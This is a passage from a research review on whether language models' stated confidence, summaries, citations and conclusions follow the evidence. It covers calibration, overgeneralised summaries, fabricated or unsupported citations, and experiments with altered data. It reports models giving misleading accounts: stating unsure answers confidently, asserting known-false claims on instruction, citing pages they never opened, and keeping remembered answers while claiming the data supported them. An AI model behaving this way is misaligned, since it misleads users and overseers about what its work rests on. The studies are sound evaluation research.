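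Lacombe and colleagues varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for thinking before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% with no thinking to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The initial gain was only ten statements, so it may be noise. Overconfidence grew more clearly, with the model's grades 6% too high on average without thinking and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens. On a second set of questions, about the strength of the evidence that various substances cause cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

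This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Yoon and colleagues that reasoning models rate their confidence better than ordinary assistants do, and that their calibration improves as they reason. Yoon and colleagues used "overconfident" to mean that a model overestimated the chance that its own answer was right, while in the climate study it meant that a model overestimated how sure the experts were. The climate study didn't measure how likely models thought their grades were to be correct, so a model that graded a statement "very high" might have given that grade only a 40% chance of being right.

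The two tasks also differ in what more reasoning can achieve. A model answering an exam question can try another approach and become less sure if the results disagree. Further thought about a climate statement produces no new measurements, and it may mainly produce reasons why a plausible-sounding sentence from an IPCC report is true. The experiments also differed, since Yoon and colleagues compared different models and told each one to consider how sure it was, while the climate study changed the thinking budget of a single model. Researchers could test which difference matters by having one model grade the climate statements at several lengths of reasoning and estimate the chance that each grade is correct.

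The climate study is probably the closer comparison for scholarly prose. Choosing between "demonstrates" and "suggests" when summarising a field requires judging its evidence, and the model's confidence that it has remembered a fact correctly is only part of that judgment.

Access to web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that models are limited more by their access to evidence than by their ability to reason. They may be right, but the IPCC prints each grade in brackets after the statement, so a search that found the original report would also have found the answer. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model could weigh the evidence itself.

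### Abstentions and errors in recent commercial models

Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. For newer commercial models, the available evidence mostly concerns abstention, the plainest way for a model to express doubt. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but 15th for its non-hallucination rate. That rate depends on how often a model abstains when it would otherwise be wrong.

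A model can rank low on the second measure without making more errors overall. Suppose that out of 100 questions, one model gets 80 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8, while another gets 50 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 35. The first makes fewer errors, but it gives a wrong answer to 60% of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with 30% for the second. Its answers are more reliable on average, but whether it answers or declines is a worse guide to whether it can answer correctly. Fable 5 also came first on the test's overall index, which balances recall against invention.

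More capable models have not always declined to answer more often. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 when asked factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, as is common, the additional answers were wrong slightly more often than right. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the public model Fable 5.1 is the same model with additional safety filters.

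Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert a claim it knew to be false when instructed to, if the harm seemed low. In such cases, the wording is confident because of the instructions, regardless of the model's internal confidence.

The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead covers the model's performance in cases that users had flagged. These cases can show whether a new model avoids known mistakes, but they over-represent questions that had previously been answered wrongly, so they can't provide an error rate for ordinary use. Users are also more likely to flag an error they can recognise than a confident claim about a field they don't know.

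Tests of Claude Opus 5 provide the most direct evidence about faithful calibration in a recent commercial model. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. The view based on training rewards predicts this mismatch, which occurred here in a model far more capable than the open ones that Zhang and colleagues studied.

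## Whether summaries and cited reports say what their sources support

When a model summarises or cites a paper, researchers can check its claim against the source instead of relying on how confident the model sounds. The model may state a finding more broadly or with more certainty than the source does, or cite a source that doesn't support the claim.

### Broader conclusions in summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They coded a conclusion as generalised if it had at least one of these features:

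- A generic describes a whole category without a number or quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense result extends a finding beyond the people in the study. One abstract reported that drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
- A recommendation tells people what to do. One abstract described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for certain patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered".

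One comparison used 100 medical articles that experts had also summarised for the digest NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

That figure is a ratio of odds, so it is larger than the ratio of frequencies. If 40% of the experts' summaries had generalised, their odds would have been 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.23, which means that 76% of the models' summaries generalised, or about twice as many. The paper's abstract describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to generalise, which is easy to misread as a ratio of frequencies.

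Most models generalised more often when asked for accuracy. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts had one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising because its models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalised. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40 of the 100 summaries, and ChatGPT-4.5, which did differ significantly, generalised in 41.

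The coding measures grammar and scope, and some of the changes it counts are harmless. Medical journals prefer the past tense, but a switch to the present would mislead few readers. Other changes could affect treatment. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, taken weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

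Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that raters' preference for confident, widely applicable answers is partly responsible. *Generics in science communication* suggests another cause. Models rated generic conclusions more highly than laypeople or experts did, so they may not treat a generic conclusion as a stronger claim that needs more support.

### More certain wording in rewrites

A claim can also become more certain without becoming broader. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested this on newer models by asking them to rewrite single sentences. In one example, a radiology report listed lung disease as a possible cause of a feature on a chest scan, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

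A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each original sentence with its rewrite, with neither labeled. It rated which one stated the finding with more certainty on a five-point scale, with "no clear difference" in the middle. It then rated the pair again in reverse order, and the researchers treated contradictory verdicts as a tie. They counted any other preference, even a slight one, as certainty distortion.

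To validate the judge, the researchers had 129 people rate 240 pairs. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. The judge is therefore at least as good as one human rater. But people agreed only weakly with one another (an agreement score of 0.25, where 1 is perfect), so the totals are more trustworthy than the rating of any single pair.

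The five main models changed the certainty of 37.5 to 64% of scientific findings when paraphrasing them, and of 44.3 to 75.3% when rewriting them as newspaper reports. For sentences from radiology reports, the range was 12.5 to 38.3%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase, and of 40% after five rounds in which it paraphrased its own previous version each time. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round.

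If training rewards confident prose, models should overstate more often than they understate, and most of these models did. GPT-5.4 was an exception, raising certainty in 15.1% of its newspaper rewrites and lowering it in about 31%. Learning from text therefore doesn't inevitably produce a bias toward certainty, and the bias may depend on how each developer trains its models.

The added certainty would be informative if models strengthened mainly the claims they had evidence for. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking the models to assess each scientific claim. The assessments had almost no relation to the changes in certainty, with a correlation of about −0.1. This counts against the idea that internal confidence shapes a model's wording, at least when it rewrites someone else's claim.

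Human writers exaggerate too. Research reviewed by Belem and colleagues suggests that the media inflate about 30% of scientific findings. Their own judge detected a change in certainty, up or down, in 23.9% of cases when it compared findings with news stories written by people. That is about half the lowest rate for a model's newspaper rewrites, although the journalists had other aims and more context. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate than the experts in their comparison, so models may differ less from press officers than from those experts.

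Even an accurate summary of an abstract can overstate a paper's findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* used a language model to rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of the same articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A system that reads only abstracts will therefore miss some of the caution that authors express in the discussion.

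### References that do not exist

Research agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. Other problems are harder to see. A source may support the claim without having influenced the answer, or the report may leave out better evidence.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in answers to 100 research questions. They classified an address as fabricated if the link was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. The share of addresses classified as fabricated ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's research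 agent. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed.

The two research agents together fabricated 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that used ordinary search. Most of that difference comes from Gemini's agent, since OpenAI's fabricated only 3.5%. On a second set of questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. All these models are more than a year old.

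### Real sources that do not support the claim

A working link is a poor guide to whether the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports and used a judge model to compare each claim with the page cited for it. They calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand. For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked, and at least 80% of the pages cited by leading commercial models were relevant. But the share of citations that passed the fact check ranged from 24% for an open model to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Almost none of GPT-5.4's links were dead, but only 48% of its citations passed.

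More searching made the results worse. The table shows the share of citations that passed when the researchers limited how many times the model could use its tools.

| Maximum tool uses | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, but their method may also contribute. When a citation follows several uncited sentences, they require the source to support all of them. They also count an uncertain verdict as a failure. A report with long stretches between citations could therefore score badly even if each source supports the sentence beside it.

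Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found low rates of citation support in three open-source systems that ranked at the top of a public leaderboard. They used GPT-5 mini to identify the sentences that needed a citation and check whether each had one that supported it. Of the sentences that needed a citation, 58.7% had a supporting one for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Missing citations count as failures, so some of the sentences that failed may be true and even well sourced.

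### Sources that did not produce the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the sentence, from a faithful one, whose source also influenced what the model wrote. If a model answers from memory and then finds a passage that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. A reader can still use the citation to check the claim, but it gives no reason to think the model would have answered differently if the passage had disagreed.

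Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that adding a few words to a passage could make a model cite it. Their model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words from its answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. This kind of edit moved the citation for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and for 3% on a set of web-based questions.

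The altered passage contained part of the answer, so citing it had some basis. The test shows that matching words can determine which passage a model cites, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, estimated more directly how often models answer from memory. They replaced a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and repeated the question. If the model still gave the original value, the answer must have come from memory. In six models with up to 14 billion parameters, this happened for 1.2 to 15.7% of classifiable claims. Larger models in the Qwen family did it more often, probably because they have memorized more. The rates also rose when the false date was further from the true one, so they depend partly on how plausible the edit was.

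The four largest models included a citation in 89 to 100% of their answers from memory, about the same share as in their answers from the passages. This fits the imitation view's prediction that citations will look right whether or not they are. However, in about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the altered value, gave the one it remembered and warned that the source seemed wrong. The researchers counted these cases as answers from the passages when they calculated the rates.

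An automatic checker that tests whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying answers that a model had given from memory. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is inevitable because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, but in their experiment the passages had been edited so that they no longer contained the model's answer. The checker still did not detect the mismatch, so weak checking software must be part of the problem.

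Citations can also leave out sources that influenced the answer. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) studied agents that search a network of linked facts and found that items an agent visited but never cited also affected its answers.

### Several pages that repeat one source

Citation checks usually treat each source as independent. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models sets of five web pages about invented places and events. In one case, every page said that a town called Veramoor was founded in 1204, but all five relied on one anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. GPT-4o mini described the date as widely documented, while Claude Opus traced it to the guess.

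A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, decided whether each answer presented the claim as established. Across 100 such cases, GPT-4o mini's answers did so 96% of the time, GPT-4.1's 62% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 29%. For GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models, the rate was between 0 and 5%. These five models accepted 79 to 100% of similar claims backed by independent primary records, so they weren't just cautious about everything.

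Two of the five models, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, seem to have relied on how unreliable the original source sounded. When the researchers wrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the citations between pages revealed the common origin, these two presented most of the claims as established. GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus still distinguished one origin from two. A strong model can therefore adjust its wording to how its sources depend on one another, which is more than we would expect if it only imitated scholarly style.

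### Evidence that the report leaves out

A report can cite accurately and still misrepresent a field. Suppose 20 studies have examined whether later school start times improve attendance, and 8 found an improvement while 12 found no change. A research agent cites only 4 studies, all of them positive, and makes 20 claims about them, 19 of which the studies support. Its citation support is 19/20, or 0.95, but its coverage, the share of relevant studies it cites, is 4/20, or 0.20.

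Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, multiplies the two figures to get "trustworthy coverage":

$$0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.19$$

Someone who checked every citation in this report would find one mistake and still be misled about school start times. They could tell from the combined score that most of the evidence is missing, but not that the selection is biased, because a report that cited two positive and two negative studies with the same accuracy would also score 0.19.

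Chaganti measured both support and coverage for a model with 4 billion parameters running on a laptop. Each of the 63 tasks came from a real paper, and the sources that paper cited counted as the relevant ones. To judge the claims, Chaganti used a small program trained to recognise when one text supports another. When given the most text from each source, the model averaged 0.58 for support, 0.40 for coverage and 0.22 for the combined score. Even when it received the right papers, it cited only about 60% of them. Leading research agents may do much better. A paper's reference list is also an imperfect record of which sources are relevant.

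A report can also leave out evidence from the sources it cites. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines "smoothing" as drawing conclusions that are more decisive than the cited documents allow. For each main conclusion, one agent collected supporting passages from the documents and another looked for passages that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where a score of 3 or more meant it was materially misleading.

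On the largest of four question sets, 27% of conclusions by OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because in a check of 73 claims, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. Two human annotators gave the same score only 58% of the time, but were nearly always within a point of each other.

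Some of the smoothed conclusions combined findings that nobody had tested together. One report recommended three ways of making models cheaper to run and said they would work together, when the evidence covered each method separately. Other conclusions left out the conditions under which a result held, or called a problem solved when the sources described partial progress. Questions about which of two approaches was more promising were especially likely to produce smoothing, perhaps because they push the agent to choose one.

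The agents often cited pages they had not opened. On the same question set, GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the other pages, Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which may leave out a study's limitations.

### Where errors enter a multi-step system

In many research systems, searchers find pages and extract or summarise them, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch and colleagues tested each part by comparing its output with the material it had received. The table shows the share of sampled outputs that had an unsupported statement or a problem with citations.

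| Part of the system | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: extracts from one page | 4% | 6% | Not tested |
| Searcher: summaries | 62% | 1% | 15% |
| Researcher: notes | 71% | 47% | 50% |
| Reporter: chapters | None | 62% | None |
| Orchestrator: final report | 31% | 17% | 93% |

Summaries of a single page were usually faithful to it. AI-Q's searcher summarised poorly because it had to combine all the pages from a search, while the other two systems summarised one page at a time. TrajectoryKit used a small model at every stage, and its orchestrator often invented a statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it.

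The researchers also traced errors in the final reports to their source and attributed 84.7% of them to AI-Q's orchestrator, mostly for missing or incomplete citations. This may understate the role of earlier stages, because the method worked backward from the final report and stopped at the first component that had made a mistake. If a researcher agent invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method would attribute the error to the orchestrator. In a check of 50 sentences, the method's labels matched human labels 76% of the time.

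A model can also judge evidence correctly but fail to convey that judgment in a summary. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the 100 claims with one weak origin, it judged 97 of them correctly. When it passed only a written summary to the next step, 76 of the 100 final answers described the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict to the summary reduced that number to 3.

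### Which remedies worked

Fabricated links were the easiest problem to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10 to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

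Smoothing decreased only when agents had both full documents and instructions to match their claims to the evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues compared four conditions on 61 questions, measuring the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more in each condition.

| Condition | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of the cited documents | 23% | 51% |
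| Full text and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The improved reports contained slightly fewer conclusions but were longer, so the agents hadn't just stopped making claims. In the researchers' example, the revised report kept the main point and added alternatives that the original had ruled out. Access to the evidence seems to help most when the instructions specify how the model should use it.

Other remedies had smaller or less certain effects. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. An instruction not to use uncited information did about as well. Each average has a standard error of three to four points, so chance may account for much of the gain. Chaganti increased the text the small model saw from each retrieved source from 400 to 1,500 characters. Citation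 support rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but coverage stayed at about 0.40 and would require better search to improve.

Rewarding correct answers didn't make citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared a 7-billion-parameter model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. None of the agents cited sources significantly more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points. The reward didn't depend on the citations, so training did not directly favor faithful ones.

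Belem and colleagues found that instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve certainty together reduced distortion in newspaper rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the instructions removed most of the bias but left many individual errors. Making the models' output less random raised distortion by 9 to 20%. In contrast, Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of overgeneralisation were 76% lower at the least random setting. The studies measured different kinds of overstatement in different models, so neither result supports a general rule about which setting to use.

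### Comparisons in which models matched experts

Models do better when they answer specific questions about a paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on research into microbes that may cause cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false or distorted statements in 75 answers each. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 2 and GPT-5 nano made 7, mostly because they misunderstood specialised methods.

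Omissions were much more common. In 67 of its 75 answers, GPT-5 left out something that the experts had included, although in 62 it also added accurate information that they hadn't mentioned. Peters and Chin-Yee cite an earlier study of clinical text in which the best models' summaries were more complete and correct than people's. In both comparisons the models received the text to work on, whereas someone writing a literature review must also find the relevant papers and decide how much weight each deserves.

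## Whether conclusions change when the evidence changes

A claim can match its source and still have come from the model's memory, so researchers test evidence grounding by changing the evidence and asking the same question again. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Longpre and colleagues set out a framework in 2021 for testing conflicts between memory and supplied text, and Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that coherent evidence in the prompt strongly affects what models answer. Recent studies apply the same idea to agents that have to draw their own conclusions from raw data.

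### Why a single run is not enough

Suppose two agents receive attendance figures from the twelve schools, which show that attendance rose after the first lesson was moved later. Both agents open the file, calculate the averages and write "Later school start times improve attendance". The first agent would have reported a fall if the figures had shown one, but the second would have written the same sentence whatever the figures showed. A reader can't tell from these reports alone which agent is which.

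In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) give a short proof of this. Let $E$ be the data, $\tau$ the record of an agent's commands and their outputs, and $a$ the agent's answer. A grader scores the run as $M(\tau, a, c^\star)$, where $c^\star$ is the benchmark's answer key.

1. Construct two agents that both produce exactly $\tau$ and $a$ when they receive $E$.
2. Let them differ only on an altered version of the data that supports another answer. The first agent switches to that answer, and the second keeps $a$.
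3. On the original data, the grader receives the same $\tau$, $a$ and $c^\star$ for both agents and must give them the same score.
4. Only the first agent's answer follows the evidence, so no score based on the original run can establish whether an answer does.

The proof covers every possible agent, including contrived ones. The record is still some evidence about real agents, since an agent that calculated the right statistic is more likely to have used it than one that never opened the file. But the finished report may reveal very little. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas often drew opposing conclusions from the same data, but 86% of their reports passed a methodological review by AI, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts.

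### Altered data with a known correct response

Zhang and Li took most of their questions from BAISBench, a multiple-choice benchmark based on published studies of gene activity in individual cells. Each question comes with the data from its study. They built their test in this order:

1. They chose questions that the data can decide. A single statistic could settle 22 of the 193 questions. For 4 of those, the original data didn't support the benchmark's own answer, which left 18.
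2. They fixed the statistic for each question before running any agents. If a question asks which cell type uses a gene most, for example, the statistic is the gene's average activity in each type.
3. They made three versions of the data. In the intact version, they only shuffled the cells and genes and changed some labels. In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence for the answer, for instance by deleting a gene. In the reversed version, they made the data support a different option.
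4. They recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked.
5. They ran the same agent on every version with the same prompt and no access to the web.

During development, one agent detected a swap because a compressed file still contained an old file name. Zhang and Li therefore ran every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove such traces.

They then defined evidence-grounded accuracy, or EGA. An answer earns credit only if it is correct on the original data, the agent reacts when the evidence disappears, and the agent switches when the evidence reverses:

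$$\text{EGA} = P\bigl[\,a(E) = c^\star \;\wedge\; \bigl(a(E_{\text{wd}}) \neq a(E) \,\vee\, \text{flag}(E_{\text{wd}})\bigr) \;\wedge\; a(E_{\text{rev}}) = c'\,\bigr]$$

Here $E_{\text{wd}}$ is the withdrawn version, $E_{\text{rev}}$ is the reversed one, and $c'$ is the option that the reversed data support. The term $\text{flag}(E_{\text{wd}})$ means the agent says that the data don't support an answer. An agent that already knows the answer can still earn full credit if it responds to the changes.

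### The PECAM1 question

One question is which of four genes (PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7) researchers used as a marker for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. The reference statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. In the original data, PECAM1 has the highest value.

For the withdrawn version, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list", then chose it anyway as "the only option left". Elimination is sensible on a multiple-choice test, since the other three genes are well-known markers of other cells. But the answer wasn't a finding from the data, and it still received full marks on the benchmark.

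For the reversed version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 now looked like the endothelial marker. The 16 runs on this question, by six agents, divided as follows:

- Three runs, all by Claude Haiku 4.5, reported that the withdrawn data couldn't support an answer and switched to PAX7 when the evidence reversed.
- Two runs by GPT-5.6 Terra kept PECAM1 without such a report when it was missing, but switched to PAX7 after the reversal. This pattern suggests elimination.
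- Eleven runs kept PECAM1 both times, which suggests recall.

Accuracy across the 16 runs on the original data was 100%, but EGA was only 19% (3/16). After the reversal, the benchmark gave full marks to the eleven runs that kept PECAM1 and no marks to the five that followed the data.

### Accuracy and grounding on eighteen questions

The table shows the results for all 18 questions. "Original answer after withdrawal" is the share of the benchmark's credit that the agent still earned after the supporting evidence was withdrawn. Biomni, a biomedical agent, ran once on each version, and the other agents ran three times.

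| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Original answer after withdrawal | Followed reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | Not tested | 72% | 67% | 39% |

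The three Claude agents averaged 95% with the data and 83% with only the question and some background, so the data added just 12 percentage points. Their average EGA was 41%. Random variation between runs doesn't explain this low figure, because answers on the intact version matched the originals 98% of the time, the same rate as when an agent repeated the original task.

When the evidence disappeared, the Claude agents stated in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. When the evidence reversed, they changed their answer to match in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

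Haiku was the least accurate agent but had the highest EGA. Part of its lead comes from runs in which it changed its answer after the withdrawal without saying that anything was missing, which EGA counts as a reaction. Under a stricter version that requires an explicit statement, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. The ranking of agents is also uncertain because there were so few questions. When Zhang and Li resampled the questions, their estimate of how often Opus followed reversed evidence ranged from 39% to 80%.

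The agents' stated confidence responded to the changes more than their answers did. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Claude agents' average confidence was 90 on intact data, 69 after the withdrawal and 77 after the reversal. When agents followed the reversed evidence, they reported that the data fully supported their answer 84% of the time, compared with 13% when they kept the original answer. This supports the view that models have a usable sense of what they know, and it counts against the prediction that they state a conclusion with the same confidence whatever happens to the evidence. But the prompt asked for these ratings. Without such a request, a user might see only the chosen answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether an agent writing a paper would weaken its wording, for example from "demonstrates" to "suggests".

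### What happens when gene names are hidden

An agent might keep its original answer because it can't analyse the data or because it relies on prior beliefs about the answer. To tell these explanations apart, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the questions with a code such as G21386. They used the same codes in the data, question, options and background, so the evidence was unchanged. The table gives the averages for the three Claude agents.

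| Measure | Gene names visible | Gene names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Original answer after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

Without the names, accuracy from the question alone fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, but accuracy with the data hardly changed, so the agents could do the analysis. They also followed reversed evidence far more often when they had no remembered answer that conflicted with it. The two GPT agents changed in the same way. This is strong evidence against the claim that a model can only repeat what people usually write, at least for agents that can run code.

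The codes also remove other clues in the names, so Zhang and Li do not claim that memory is the only cause. One of their comparisons does not support the memory explanation. Among runs with visible names, agents followed the reversal 62% of the time when they had answered correctly without data and 57% when they hadn't. If memory were the main obstacle, the first figure should be lower than the second. However, the second group is small, because agents answered most questions correctly without data.

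Hiding the names helped less after a withdrawal because an agent could still check the three remaining genes, find that none fitted and choose the missing one.

Names can also affect the reasons a model gives. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, asked Claude to rank possible cancer drug targets using only the supplied measurements. In colorectal cancer, the well-known gene KRAS ranked first under its name and fifth under a code. With the name visible, Claude justified its choice by citing "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors". That is true of KRAS, but the measurements didn't show it. The phrase reads like a finding from the analysis, and only comparison with the coded version shows that it came from memory.

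Across four cancers, hiding the names changed 16% of the top 20 choices, although both lists contained the same number of approved drug targets. Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the change. Cuccarese doesn't argue that the rankings made with the names hidden are better, since knowing that drugs can act on KRAS helps someone choose a target. But a user who asked for an analysis of the table can't tell how much of the answer came from it.

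A model that relies on names to answer questions is less accurate when the names are hidden. In *GenoMorph* (2026), a text-only version of Qwen3 lost 39.66 percentage points of accuracy on questions about genes and disease when codes replaced the names. Claude agents lost only three points because they could get the answer from the data.

Zhang and Li also removed the influence of memory by using four synthetic genetics problems from the GeneBench-Pro benchmark, in which an edit changes the true answer by a known amount. In one, agents estimated how much the strength of a certain DNA structure differed between patients and healthy people. The true difference was 2.40, and Opus estimated 1.87. When the researchers swapped the two groups, the true difference became −2.40 and Opus estimated −1.87. Its estimate changed sign exactly as the true difference did, but it scored zero both times because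 it wasn't close enough to the true value. Across the four problems, the Claude agents' answers changed in step with the truth 53% of the time. Repeated runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, so most of the failures probably came from imprecise analysis.

### Whether scores reward following the evidence

A good grader should score an agent that follows reversed evidence higher than one that ignores it. Zhang and Li measured this with a version of AUROC, the probability that a run that followed the reversal would outscore one that didn't. A value near 0 means the grader nearly always gives the higher score to the run that ignored the evidence.

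| Grader | Score |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's own marking | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, told to judge grounding | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told to judge grounding | 0.73 |

The benchmark's score is low largely because it compares each answer with the original key and can't detect that the data have changed. The judges' scores are more informative. Both judges read a shortened record of the agent's work, including any statement that evidence was missing, but they also had the original key and nobody told them about the edits. Their scores almost exactly matched the benchmark's until the researchers told them that matching the key wasn't enough and that answers unsupported by the agent's own analysis should score low.

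The answer key may distract a judge from the evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied judges that look for errors in news summaries. When the judge saw the article, a larger share of its complaints pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain, though a reference helped on questions with a single right answer. A judge's own knowledge can also interfere. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) finds that judges often fail to follow a supplied answer that conflicts with that knowledge. In the gene experiment, both the key and common knowledge favoured the original answer, so the results don't show which influenced the judges more.

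These scores matter for training as well as for comparing models. In ordinary use, nobody reverses the data, and the answer key usually agrees with them. A developer who rewarded agreement with the key would then reward recalling the answer as much as deriving it from the data. If recall takes less work, training could favour it.

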